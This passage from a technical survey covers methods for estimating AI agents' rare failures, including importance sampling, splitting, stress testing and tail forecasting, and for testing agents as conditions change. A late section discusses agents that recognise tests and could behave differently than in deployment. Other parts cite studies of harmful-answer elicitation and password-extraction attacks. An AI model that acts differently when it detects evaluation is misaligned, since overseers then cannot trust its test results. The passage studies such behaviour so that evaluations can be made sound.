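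The method goes wrong when *χ*² is large. Suppose the agent also misreads amounts in one foreign currency. Requests in that currency make up another 1 in 1,000, and 10% of them end in a ruinous refund, so the true failure rate doubles to 1 in 5,000. The evaluator is focusing on forgeries and includes the currency in only 1 in 100,000 test requests, each with a weight of 100. Out of 500 tests, about 499 will contain no currency failure and give an estimate of about half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single currency failure will add five percentage points to the estimate, making it about 250 times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but individual tests will hardly ever give one close to the true rate.

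The evaluator can't detect the problem from the results, because in 499 tests every failure has the same small weight. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator cannot use observed weights to certify that a test covers failures nobody has observed. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that some methods of this kind can dangerously underestimate a failure probability without any diagnostic revealing it. Drawing half the test cases from the deployment mix is a partial remedy that keeps every weight at or below 2. This rules out the wild overestimates, but a test of 2,000 episodes would still miss the currency failure about nine times in ten.

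### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* doesn't require the evaluator to know which cases are dangerous, but it does require a score for how close an episode is to failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe it as replacing one very rare event with a series of more common ones:

P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

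For example, a shop might define failure as a backlog of 1,000 cases, with intermediate levels at 250, 500 and 750. The evaluator starts 1,000 simulated episodes, and 100 of them reach a backlog of 250. The evaluator saves the simulator's state at each of those points and continues ten copies from it with fresh randomness. If a tenth of the runs at each later stage also reach the next level, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the copies behaved independently, a relative standard error of 10% would take about 3,600 runs at each of the four stages, or 14,400 partial episodes in total. Ordinary simulation would need about a million full episodes for the same precision.

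Splitting is better suited to a backlog, which builds up gradually, than to an agent that can go from an ordinary conversation to a $100,000 payment in one step. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used a close relative of splitting to estimate how often a small language model turns a story toxic. Their algorithm pauses unfinished stories at intervals and groups them by a measure of progress. It copies stories in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting the stories' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimates are right on average however the stories are grouped, but they vary much more under some groupings, so the choice of measure matters.

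For one opening, the true probability was about 1 in 80,000, and each estimate used 14,336 samples. Plain sampling would have produced an estimate of zero about 84% of the time.

| How the algorithm grouped unfinished stories | Estimates of zero | Efficiency (plain sampling = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91% | 0.18 |
| By how toxic the story was so far | 6% | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal state, then by toxicity | 3% | 2.16 |

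Grouping by toxicity alone rarely gave an estimate of zero, but the estimates varied so widely that plain sampling was more efficient. Even the best grouping only halved the number of samples needed.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way for a system to fail, whereas importance sampling and splitting estimate a rate. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) use a search algorithm to choose the disturbance at each step of a simulation. The algorithm gets a fixed reward if the episode ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty that grows with how far the episode was from failing. At each earlier step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest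 total reward.

Suppose a refund agent pays a customer twice if the payment service times out (a 1% chance) and the customer then writes again (a 30% chance). That path has a probability of 0.3%. If the agent also pays twice if three unrelated faults all occur, each with a 1% chance, that second path has a probability of one in a million. The search would favour the first path, which is also the one the shop should fix first.

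Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Their search for failures found a near collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. In several of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude in the seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. Others depended on a pilot initially doing the opposite of what the system advised, which pilots don't normally do.

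Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then chose the disturbances, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate study of nearly six million simulated encounters without such a search, a version of ACAS X allowed a near collision in about 1 in 5,700. Lee and colleagues also could not tell whether the other 82 encounters were safe or the search had missed a near collision.

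The probability of the most likely path to failure can also be far lower than the total probability of failure. If one path has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others have a probability of one in ten million each, the agent fails about once in 1,000 episodes. Fixing the most likely path would reduce the failure rate by only 0.1%.

Lee and colleagues also searched for cases where a new system fails and an older one doesn't, which would suit a shop deciding whether to accept an upgrade. Later work applied these ideas to driverless cars. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than the original search algorithm and found failures that were more likely to occur. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) presents a method that also ranks failures by likelihood and doesn't require access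 to the internals of the car's software.

### Using an agent's past failures

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) is an early study of rare failures in agents that learn. It tested agents trained to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall or to keep a simulated humanoid standing. One of the humanoid agents failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance of finding a single failure.

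Uesato and colleagues had too few failures to learn from, so they used episodes from earlier in the agent's training, when weaker versions failed more often. They trained a model on these episodes to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. To find a failure, they generated many starting conditions and ran the agent on the one the model rated most likely to cause a failure. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, increasing the probability of each starting condition in proportion to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, so that a condition with 100 times the predicted chance of another had its probability multiplied by a factor ten times as large.

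| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians for five agents, and the last two show the episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. For the typical agent, guided search found a failure with 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. Estimating the rate took only 14 times fewer episodes in driving and 34 times fewer with the humanoid, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

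The method also helped the researchers choose between agents. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent by random testing, 36 never failed, so they could not rank those 36. Using guided sampling, they picked a version that was over three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen, on average, by random testing.

This approach depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its predecessors. If a refund agent's early versions accepted forgeries and the latest version misreads a currency, the predictor will direct most of the testing towards forgeries. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated failure rate can be too low if the predictor underestimates the danger of some conditions. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, so that the evaluator never needs more than twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

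### Rare answers from language models

A language model can fail on a request that it has handled correctly many times, because its answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was sent once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was sent 10,000 times. The researchers also sampled from an altered model that gave harmful answers more often, then weighted the results to correct for the alteration. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

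Harmless rewording of a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For one request, it raised the model Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk in deployment.

Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their most easily verified tests, for events rarer than one in ten million, their method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is impressive for such rare events, but both models were far smaller than those behind today's leading agents.

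Both methods start from a given request, so a shop could use them to estimate how often its agent would accept a particular forged document, but not how many forgeries it will receive.

### When the simulator has the wrong probabilities

In the importance sampling example, the evaluator had to know that one request in 1,000 comes with a forgery. If the true figure were one in 200, the estimate would be five times too low, and running more episodes would make it more precise without correcting the error. Parulekar and Liu's version of splitting has the same problem because it replaces a language model's internal states with samples from a fitted distribution. Its estimates are reliable only to the extent that this distribution matches the real one.

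Regimes make such errors easy to miss. Suppose the payment service times out on 1% of calls. If timeouts are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in a million. But if a timeout has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64%, or 6,400 times higher. The overall timeout rate can be 1% in both cases, so comparing it with the real service's rate wouldn't reveal that independence was wrongly assumed. Under that assumption, a search for likely failures would exclude three timeouts in a row as too improbable.

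Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time given the simulator's current state. An evaluator can still use their method with persistent outages by making "the payment service is down" part of that state, but should also check that simulated outages last as long as real ones.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Another approach is to measure how close the agent comes to failure on each test case and use this to project how much worse the worst case will be in a larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given query produces a particular bad behaviour. Some queries will have a higher elicitation probability than others, even if none of them produces the behaviour during testing.

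Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of queries with a score of at least *ψ*, and *a* and *b* are the fitted constants. Extending the line from a test of only 1,000 queries gives the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. The line approximately fits the tails of many common distributions, but not all.

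Suppose the worst 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% (10⁻⁴), and the worst 0.1% have at least 0.1% (10⁻³). The line implies that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters. The next two exponents are −2.25 and −1.69, so the worst query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 0.56%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2.1%.

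Jones and colleagues tested this on four older Claude models, using queries that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

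With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of the chance of at least one bad answer in a deployment of up to 500,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. These forecasts are useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but too rough for setting an insurance premium.

Agents would be harder to forecast because they can reach the same bad outcome through many sequences of actions. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one specified answer directly from the model, but an evaluator would have to run an agent repeatedly on each request. When Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, they needed 100 to 500 answers per query.

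### Training an agent to be easier to forecast

The forecast fails if the worst cases in deployment don't follow the line extrapolated from the test results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the chance that a model would begin its reply to a real user's toxic prompt with an offensive word. Their forecasts for the worst prompts were too low for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum identify three sources of error: random variation in the top scores, a tail that curves instead of staying straight, and a rare kind of input that appears in deployment but not in the test.

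They trained the model to make the forecasts more accurate, rather than improving the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large collection of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that stood in for deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. To stop the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous, they blocked adjustments that would have raised a task's risk score.

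In one experiment, users tried to extract a secret password from a language model. Only 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model only to keep the password secret reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

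In the other experiment, an agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. Training for predictability reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for training the agent to do well. Training for predictability did better only after the researchers used the training tasks to correct both agents' forecasts, when it reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26. It also raised the agent's average reward by 27% and reduced its worst shortfall to less than a third of the original.

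The training has drawbacks. It requires risk scores for sets of tasks as large as the simulated deployments, so it saves effort only if the evaluator later needs many forecasts. In a run with a fixed split and nothing to stop the training from raising risk scores, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from 11% to over 50%. In the first attempts on the toxic prompts, the training ruined the models' replies. A gentler version avoided this but reduced the squared error by a factor of only about three.

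### A regime missing from the distribution

The trapped layouts resemble a hidden regime because most small tests contained none. But the training tasks included them, and Schwarzer and Niekum knew how common they were because they had built the environment. In another experiment, they drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the others. Training still worked, but only because it used samples from both. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A line fitted to 1,000 ordinary refund requests may predict the worst of 100,000 ordinary requests, but it contains no information about a carrier's collapse.

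An evaluator can build the missing regime in a simulator and estimate the agent's failure rate there. Suppose simulation gives the exact rates of ruinous refunds: one per million episodes in ordinary months and one per 10,000 in crises. The overall rate still depends on how common crises are. The refund shop's two-year record might contain no crises, or it might contain one five-month crisis, which would put the estimated share of time in crisis at 21%. If requests arrive at the same rate throughout, the overall estimate is 1 ruinous refund per million episodes in the first case and about 22 in the second. The true share is 4.8%, which gives a rate of 5.7 per million.

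Running another million simulated episodes would not narrow that range, because the evaluator sets how often crises occur in the simulator. The evaluator should therefore report the failure rate within each simulated regime separately from the estimate of how often that regime occurs. The shop can then update the overall failure rate when it learns more about how often crises occur, without testing the agent again.

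## Testing an agent while the regime changes

An agent can pass one test in ordinary conditions and another in a crisis, and still do badly for a while when a crisis begins. Separate tests don't detect this drop in performance because evaluators usually start each one afresh and give the agent time to settle. To measure it, the evaluator has to keep the agent running while the regime changes.

### What a switch costs

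Suppose a refund agent can handle a claim in two ways. Its quick method relies on the carrier's tracking data and succeeds on 98% of claims in ordinary times, but only 60% when the carrier has failed. Its careful method asks customers for evidence and succeeds on 94% in ordinary times and 90% when the carrier has failed. If each condition is tested separately and the agent has time to settle on the better method, it scores 98% in ordinary times and 90% when the carrier has failed.

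The shop gets 100 requests a day. The carrier fails for ten days, and nobody tells the agent. Complaints about wrong decisions take three days to arrive, so the agent keeps using the quick method until then. On day 4, a third of its requests are already under way with the quick method.

| Days | Carrier | Agent's method | Agent's daily successes | Best possible | Extra failures over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
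| 1–3 | Failed | Quick | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | Failed | Mostly careful | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 5–10 | Failed | Careful | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 11–14 | Working | Careful | 94 | 98 | 16 |
| 15–22 | Working | Quick | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 23–24 | Working | Careful | 94 | 98 | 8 |
| 25–30 | Working | Quick | 98 | 98 | 0 |

*Detection delay* is the time between a switch and the agent's response. Here it is three days when the carrier fails and four when it recovers. *Recovery time* is how long the agent takes to return to its settled success rate, which is four days in both cases. The *loss during adjustment* is the number of extra failures in that time, 100 after the first switch and 16 after the second. On day 23 the agent responds to a switch that hasn't happened, and this *false alarm* causes another eight failures.

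*Regret* is an agent's total shortfall against a reference policy, a decision rule used for comparison. A policy with constant access to the current regime would have had 124 fewer failures than the agent over the 30 days. No real agent could match it, because evidence of a switch takes time to arrive. A fairer reference policy would include a model of how the regimes behave but receive only the data available to the agent.

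The agent's average success during the ten-day failure is 80%, so its error rate is twice that in the separate test. For a failure lasting *L* days, where *L* is at least four, average success is 90 − 100/*L* percent, which is 65% for a four-day failure and 89% for a 100-day one. Separate tests are therefore most misleading when regimes are short.

An agent that responds to weaker evidence can detect switches sooner but will have more false alarms. Suppose staff check ten requests a day, and a switch raises the failure rate from 2% to 10%. The table shows how detection speed and false alarms depend on the number of failures needed to trigger a response.

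| Failures needed in one day | Average time to detect the switch | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 days | 5.5 days |
| 2 | 3.8 days | 62 days |
| 3 | 14 days | Over 3 years |

The best choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. In the refund example, using the quick method for a day during a carrier failure causes 30 extra failures, while a day of needless caution causes four. The shop should therefore accept quite a few false alarms.

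### A key that stops working

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can notice that a rule it has learned no longer holds. In MiniGrid, a simple simulated world, the agent had 24 steps to unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the blue one opened the door for the first 20 episodes and the green one for the next 20, and the agent was not told about the change. The red key matched the door's colour but never worked.

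Their system, EvoBelief, records what the agent learns as rules that later evidence can contradict. A rule can guide the agent's plans only after evidence from at least two episodes supports it. If the rule then fails, the system narrows or withdraws it and runs new experiments. The researchers compared this with an agent that learned no rules and with WorldEvolver, an earlier system that stores past events and facts. All three used Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives success rates before and after the key changed.

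| Task | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the right key | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |
| Also shut the door before lifting the box | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Also open the door in a separate step | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |

Comparing results from before and after the switch can mislead in two ways. EvoBelief's jump from 62% to 95% doesn't mean changing the key helped, because the agent spent many of the early episodes learning the rules. The agent without learned rules lost almost nothing at the switch because it had never learned which key worked. To separate the effect of the switch from the effect of practice, an evaluator needs matching runs in which the key stays the same.

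In one run, the agent failed in episodes 21 and 22, the first two after the switch, succeeded again in episode 24, and confirmed the new rule in episode 26. Without experiments, the system succeeded in less than 1% of episodes. Requiring repeated evidence made little difference, as success was 70% with the requirement and 68% when the researchers let rules guide the agent after a single supporting observation. One observation is reliable in this world because actions always have the same result under the same conditions. It would be less reliable in a shop, where a refund may fail by chance.

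Each figure in the table covers 60 episodes but only three runs, with one switch per run. The results are therefore good evidence about these tasks but weaker evidence about how recovery varies between switches.

### Choosing specialists as conditions change

Regret is hard to measure in most environments because nobody knows the best policy. Alzahrani (2026), in *Conservative Meta-Agent Search*, solved this by building a simulated market as part of the MetaInvest-Bench benchmark. A hidden Markov chain moves the market between five regimes: growth, inflation, stress, recovery and a flat market. The system being tested chooses a team from specialist agents, such as one for economic trends and one for extreme losses. The simulator sets how useful each specialist is in each regime, so the evaluator can calculate the best sequence of teams and measure regret against it.

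That sequence accounts for the loss from changing teams, which matters because the best response to a very short regime may be to make no change. However, the calculation uses the specialists' assigned abilities, which real language models may not match exactly.

Alzahrani ran 96 simulated histories, each with 96 scored weeks and about 22 chances to change the team. The methods he compared included his own, CMAS, which replaces a team only after the new one has done clearly better on the same simulated data.

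| Method | Regret | Updates needed to recover | Needless replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.226 | 7.3 | – |
| Fixed team of six | 0.183 | 6.2 | – |
| Hand-written rules | 0.158 | 4.3 | 7.1% |
| Strongest adaptive rival | 0.116 | 3.1 | 8.2% |
| CMAS | 0.104 | 2.7 | 3.4% |

A needless replacement is one whose true improvement was no larger than a preset margin, so it is similar to a false alarm. The percentages are shares of all decisions about whether to change the team. CMAS made fewer needless replacements and also recovered slightly faster, though recovery still took nearly three monthly updates. Alzahrani stopped counting recovery time at eight updates, so the average recovery times for the fixed systems may be too low.

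The regime in this test is only partly hidden, because every method sees a description of current conditions before it decides. When Alzahrani shuffled these descriptions, CMAS's score on new conditions fell from 0.48 to 0.40, below the 0.44 its strongest rival scored with accurate descriptions. The test therefore mostly measures how well a system uses a description of the regime. Alzahrani designed the simulator and reimplemented the rival methods, and he acknowledges that the simulator results do not establish how CMAS would perform elsewhere.

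### Winning before anything changes

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested agents under several difficulties at once in WildGrid, a grid game whose conditions change during an episode. Every 25 steps, the reliability of actions and the energy they use can change. The game moves the player to another location every 50 steps, and at step 100 the player's movement and sensing can get worse. The player sees only a five-by-five area, and up to 20% of its squares can be shown incorrectly.

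Win rates in this game are a poor measure of adaptation because an agent that finishes quickly can win without adapting. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini's winning games lasted 23 steps on average, so many of them ended before the first change. Even on the largest grid, the average winning game for each GPT and Gemini model ended before step 100. An evaluator could fix this by starting some games just before a change and scoring only what happens after it.

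The models used noticeably different strategies. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early steps looking around than the other leading models, and its winning games were the shortest on every grid. Qwen3 used up its energy trying things out without looking first, and almost never won. But the game's instructions included a warning that the environment could change, and a change could appear in the event log, so an agent didn't always have to detect one on its own.

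### What separates agents that adapt

More recent models also lose performance after an unannounced change. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 256 simulated decision problems in areas such as finance and healthcare. Each model had to learn which facts about a case mattered, and could test invented cases before deciding real ones. Partway through, one relevant fact stopped mattering, another took its place, and a third began to have the opposite effect.

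On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 53. Six of the eight models had learned enough before the change for a drop to be possible, and their scores fell by an average of 27 points immediately after it. By the end, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. GPT-6 Sol's overall score was almost the same with and without the change, so the overall score alone would not have shown its drop.

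The models with the highest main scores were also better at identifying what had changed, and the top four ranked in the same order on both measures. Testing more cases mattered less. DeepSeek tested 113 cases on average and Gemini 88, yet Gemini scored higher, and forcing models to test more lowered the average score by two points. In 36% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, models described the rules the same way before and after the change. They were especially bad at detecting that a familiar fact now had the opposite effect.

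Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, studied a setting closer to ordinary office work. Agents had three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, but only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed silently during a 90-turn session. Ye copied each session at the point of change and continued it in three ways to isolate the effect of the change. The table shows how often agents completed the task over the next 25 turns.

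| Model | No switch | Switch to tools that had worked before | Switch to tools that had never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models performed better when familiar conditions returned than when new ones appeared. GPT-5.5 did well partly by calling several groups of tools at once. This is a useful safeguard when looking up free times in a calendar, but an agent that tried several payment services at once could refund a customer more than once.

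Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. On Ye's measure of how consistently agents chose the working tools, GPT-5.5 improved from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two hardly changed. Some agents that seem unable to adapt may only need clearer instructions, and a shop can check this with little effort before replacing an agent.

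Adapting quickly to a new regime is not always enough. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents managed a simulated company for 132 months, and most of the failures came between months 40 and 60, when conditions turned from favourable to adverse. A human player had built up over $150 million in cash before the downturn, while most of the agents still had about the $15 million they started with. Only Qwen3.5-9B built a reserve comparable to the human's, and it survived. By the time the other agents could detect the downturn, they had too little money to respond.

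### Choosing how and when to switch

The regime should switch about as often as it does in deployment, or the evaluator should report results for several switching frequencies. Frequent switches provide more evidence about how agents adjust, but they favour cautious agents that use one method in every regime. They may also end a regime before a slower agent has recovered. If the evaluator measures the loss per switch and the settled success rate separately, a formula like the one for the refund agent can combine them for any regime long enough for the agent to recover.

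The evaluator should also switch back to the earlier regime. EvoBelief's key changes only once, a permanent break in the terms used here, so the test can't show whether the agent would remember the blue key if it started working again. Ye's sessions do include returns to an earlier regime. For a shop, the second carrier failure may be the more informative test, because a good agent should recover faster the second time.

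Cues about a regime change should be as visible in the test as they would be in use. If the agent will work for a shop that receives strike notices, the test should include them, while a test of surprise failures should leave them out. Running the test with and without notices shows whether an agent fails because it doesn't notice the switch or because it doesn't know how to respond. If it still fails when told about the switch, better detection won't fix the problem.

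An agent's memory of earlier episodes can help or harm it. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play text games repeatedly to learn their hidden rules. With Kimi K3, keeping complete records of earlier games worked at least as well as five other methods, including several that summarised the lessons. With Claude Opus 5, a method that rewrote the agent's instructions after each game scored highest. But after one failed attempt to combine ingredients, it added a rule that also forbade many other combinations, including one that would have worked. The games' rules never changed. If they had, a mistaken or outdated summary could have done more damage, because the agent would no longer have had the original evidence to check it against.

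An evaluator who keeps an agent's memory from one run to the next also has to vary when the regime switches. If the switch always comes after episode 20, the agent may learn to expect it, and developers may tune the agent to that episode even if its memory is wiped. The evaluator can instead give the regime a one-in-ten chance of ending after each episode. Regimes then last ten episodes on average, and the time since the last switch doesn't help predict the next one. Some runs should have no switch, so that the evaluator can count false alarms. The timing of holiday peaks shouldn't be random, since the agent should know the calendar and prepare.

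### How much small worlds can tell us

In most of these tests, the rules change all at once and the agent soon sees the result of each action. In a shop, however, a carrier may get worse over several weeks, and customers may complain days after a mistake or never. Gradual change and late or missing feedback make a switch harder to detect, so recovery times on a grid are poor predictors of recovery times in a shop.

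An agent that struggles in a simple world may do better in a complicated one, although Wang and colleagues suggest roughly the opposite about AdaExploreBench. Small worlds often have arbitrary rules, such as a box that can be lifted only when a door is shut, and an agent's general knowledge doesn't help with those. The same agent may know a great deal about carrier strikes, so it could do better in the shop than on the grid, even though the shop is more complicated.

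Comparisons that isolate a cause seem more likely than scores or rankings to carry over to other environments. EvoBelief needed experiments to learn which key worked, and agents elsewhere may also need a way to check whether an old rule still holds. The shop can test this by replaying a past carrier failure in a simulator, starting the failure at a random time, and comparing its agent with and without such checks.

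### When the test is a regime of its own

An agent may also recognise when it is being tested. If it behaves differently as a result, the test is itself a regime, and one that never occurs in deployment. More tests of the same kind would then measure the agent's behaviour in tests more precisely without showing how it behaves with customers.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that the amount of information an agent can extract about whether it is being tested or deployed limits how much its behaviour can differ between the two. An agent with no such information can't behave differently on purpose, but a little information can allow a noticeable difference. Suppose tests and deployment are equally common, and an agent's best guess about which it is in is right 55% of the time. It has less than 1% of the information it would need to be certain, yet the probability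 that it takes a given action could differ by up to ten percentage points between tests and deployment. If its best guess were right 90% of the time, the difference could be up to 80 points.

These are upper limits, so an agent that recognises every test may still behave the same way in tests as elsewhere. The result also concerns behaviour rather than scores. An agent that behaves identically in a test and in a shop can still score lower in the shop if the requests there are harder.

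Frontier models can often recognise tests, but the measured rate depends heavily on the method. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 11% of the variation in their measurements came from which model had produced the examples of ordinary use. Changing that model could alter the ranking of the models under test. Prompts that were good at revealing recognition in one model did little better than chance on others. A recognition rate therefore means little without details of how it was measured.

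Ye searched the written reasoning of two models for explicit references to a benchmark, test or experiment, and found none in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo V2.5. This is weak evidence that the models had not recognised the test, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

A model that mentions a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes a case where an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

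A shop can partly check whether its agent acts differently when it recognizes a test by comparing the agent's decisions on test requests with its decisions on similar real ones. If they match in ordinary months, recognizing tests probably isn't distorting the agent's score for ordinary conditions. The shop can't make the same comparison for a crisis until it has used the agent during one.

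## A worked case of trading agents in rising and falling markets

Stock markets suit these methods because daily prices go back decades and include several crashes. An evaluator can *backtest* a trading agent, which means running it on past data as if each day were today and recording what it would have earned. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) used twenty years of data to backtest two agents built on language models, and compared their results in rising and falling markets. The agents did badly in both, but the evidence about falling markets comes from a single year.

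Most of the results are *Sharpe ratios*, which measure return relative to risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe investment) / standard deviation of returns

If a portfolio earns 11% a year with an annual standard deviation of 16%, and safe bonds pay 3% a year, its Sharpe ratio is (11 − 3)/16 = 0.5. A ratio estimated from *T* years of returns has a standard error of roughly 1/√*T*, so the 95% interval from one year of returns is almost four units wide.

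### From six months to twenty years

Developers had reported impressive results from short tests. FinMem, an agent with a layered memory of past events, traded five stocks for six months. FinAgent, which uses tools and reads price charts, traded six stocks for six months, and TradingAgents traded three stocks for three months. The longest test that Li and colleagues list covered two years.

They began by repeating a test covering October 2022 to April 2023, for which FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla while the shares fell 20%. In the repeat, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both results still beat holding the shares, but on Netflix neither agent matched the 43% gain from buying and holding. On Microsoft, FinMem's reported 23% gain became a 22% loss in a test two months longer, but another team ran the longer test, so the extra months may not explain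 the whole difference.

Li and colleagues then built FINSABER, a backtesting system with prices, news and company filings, and used it to test the agents on data from 2004 to 2024. At the start of each year, it picks stocks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 index at the time, including those that later disappeared from the market. Leaving out those companies causes *survivorship bias*, which can be large. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) calculated that equal holdings in 56 of today's largest US companies would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

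Most of the agents' advantage disappeared in the longer test. FinMem's Sharpe ratio on Tesla, which its developers had reported as 2.68, was 0.64 over the long period, about the same as buy-and-hold's 0.63. In FINSABER's tests on five stocks picked at random each year, the Sharpe ratios were 0.32 for buy-and-hold, 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Among stocks with strong recent gains, FinAgent earned the highest average return of any strategy, 14% a year, but took so much risk that its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buy-and-hold.

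### Scores in bull and bear years

To compare regimes, Li and colleagues labelled each calendar year by the S&P 500's change from the first trading day to the last. A rise of at least 20% made it a bull year, a fall of at least 20% made it a bear year, and anything else was sideways. They then averaged each strategy's one-year Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
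| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Buy-and-hold scored 0.48 in sideways years. Li and colleagues concluded that the agents were too cautious when prices rose and too aggressive when they fell. They wrote that FinAgent halved buy-and-hold's shortfall in bear markets, but in their figures FinAgent did worse than buy-and-hold. They may have meant that FinAgent's score was less than half as negative as FinMem's.

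Negative Sharpe ratios are weak evidence of aggressive trading. FINSABER's formulas include no interest on uninvested money, yet they subtract a safe return of 3% a year from the agent's return. An agent that stayed mostly in cash and lost 1% with a standard deviation of 4% would score (−1 − 3)/4 = −1, the same as an agent that lost 37% with a standard deviation of 40%.

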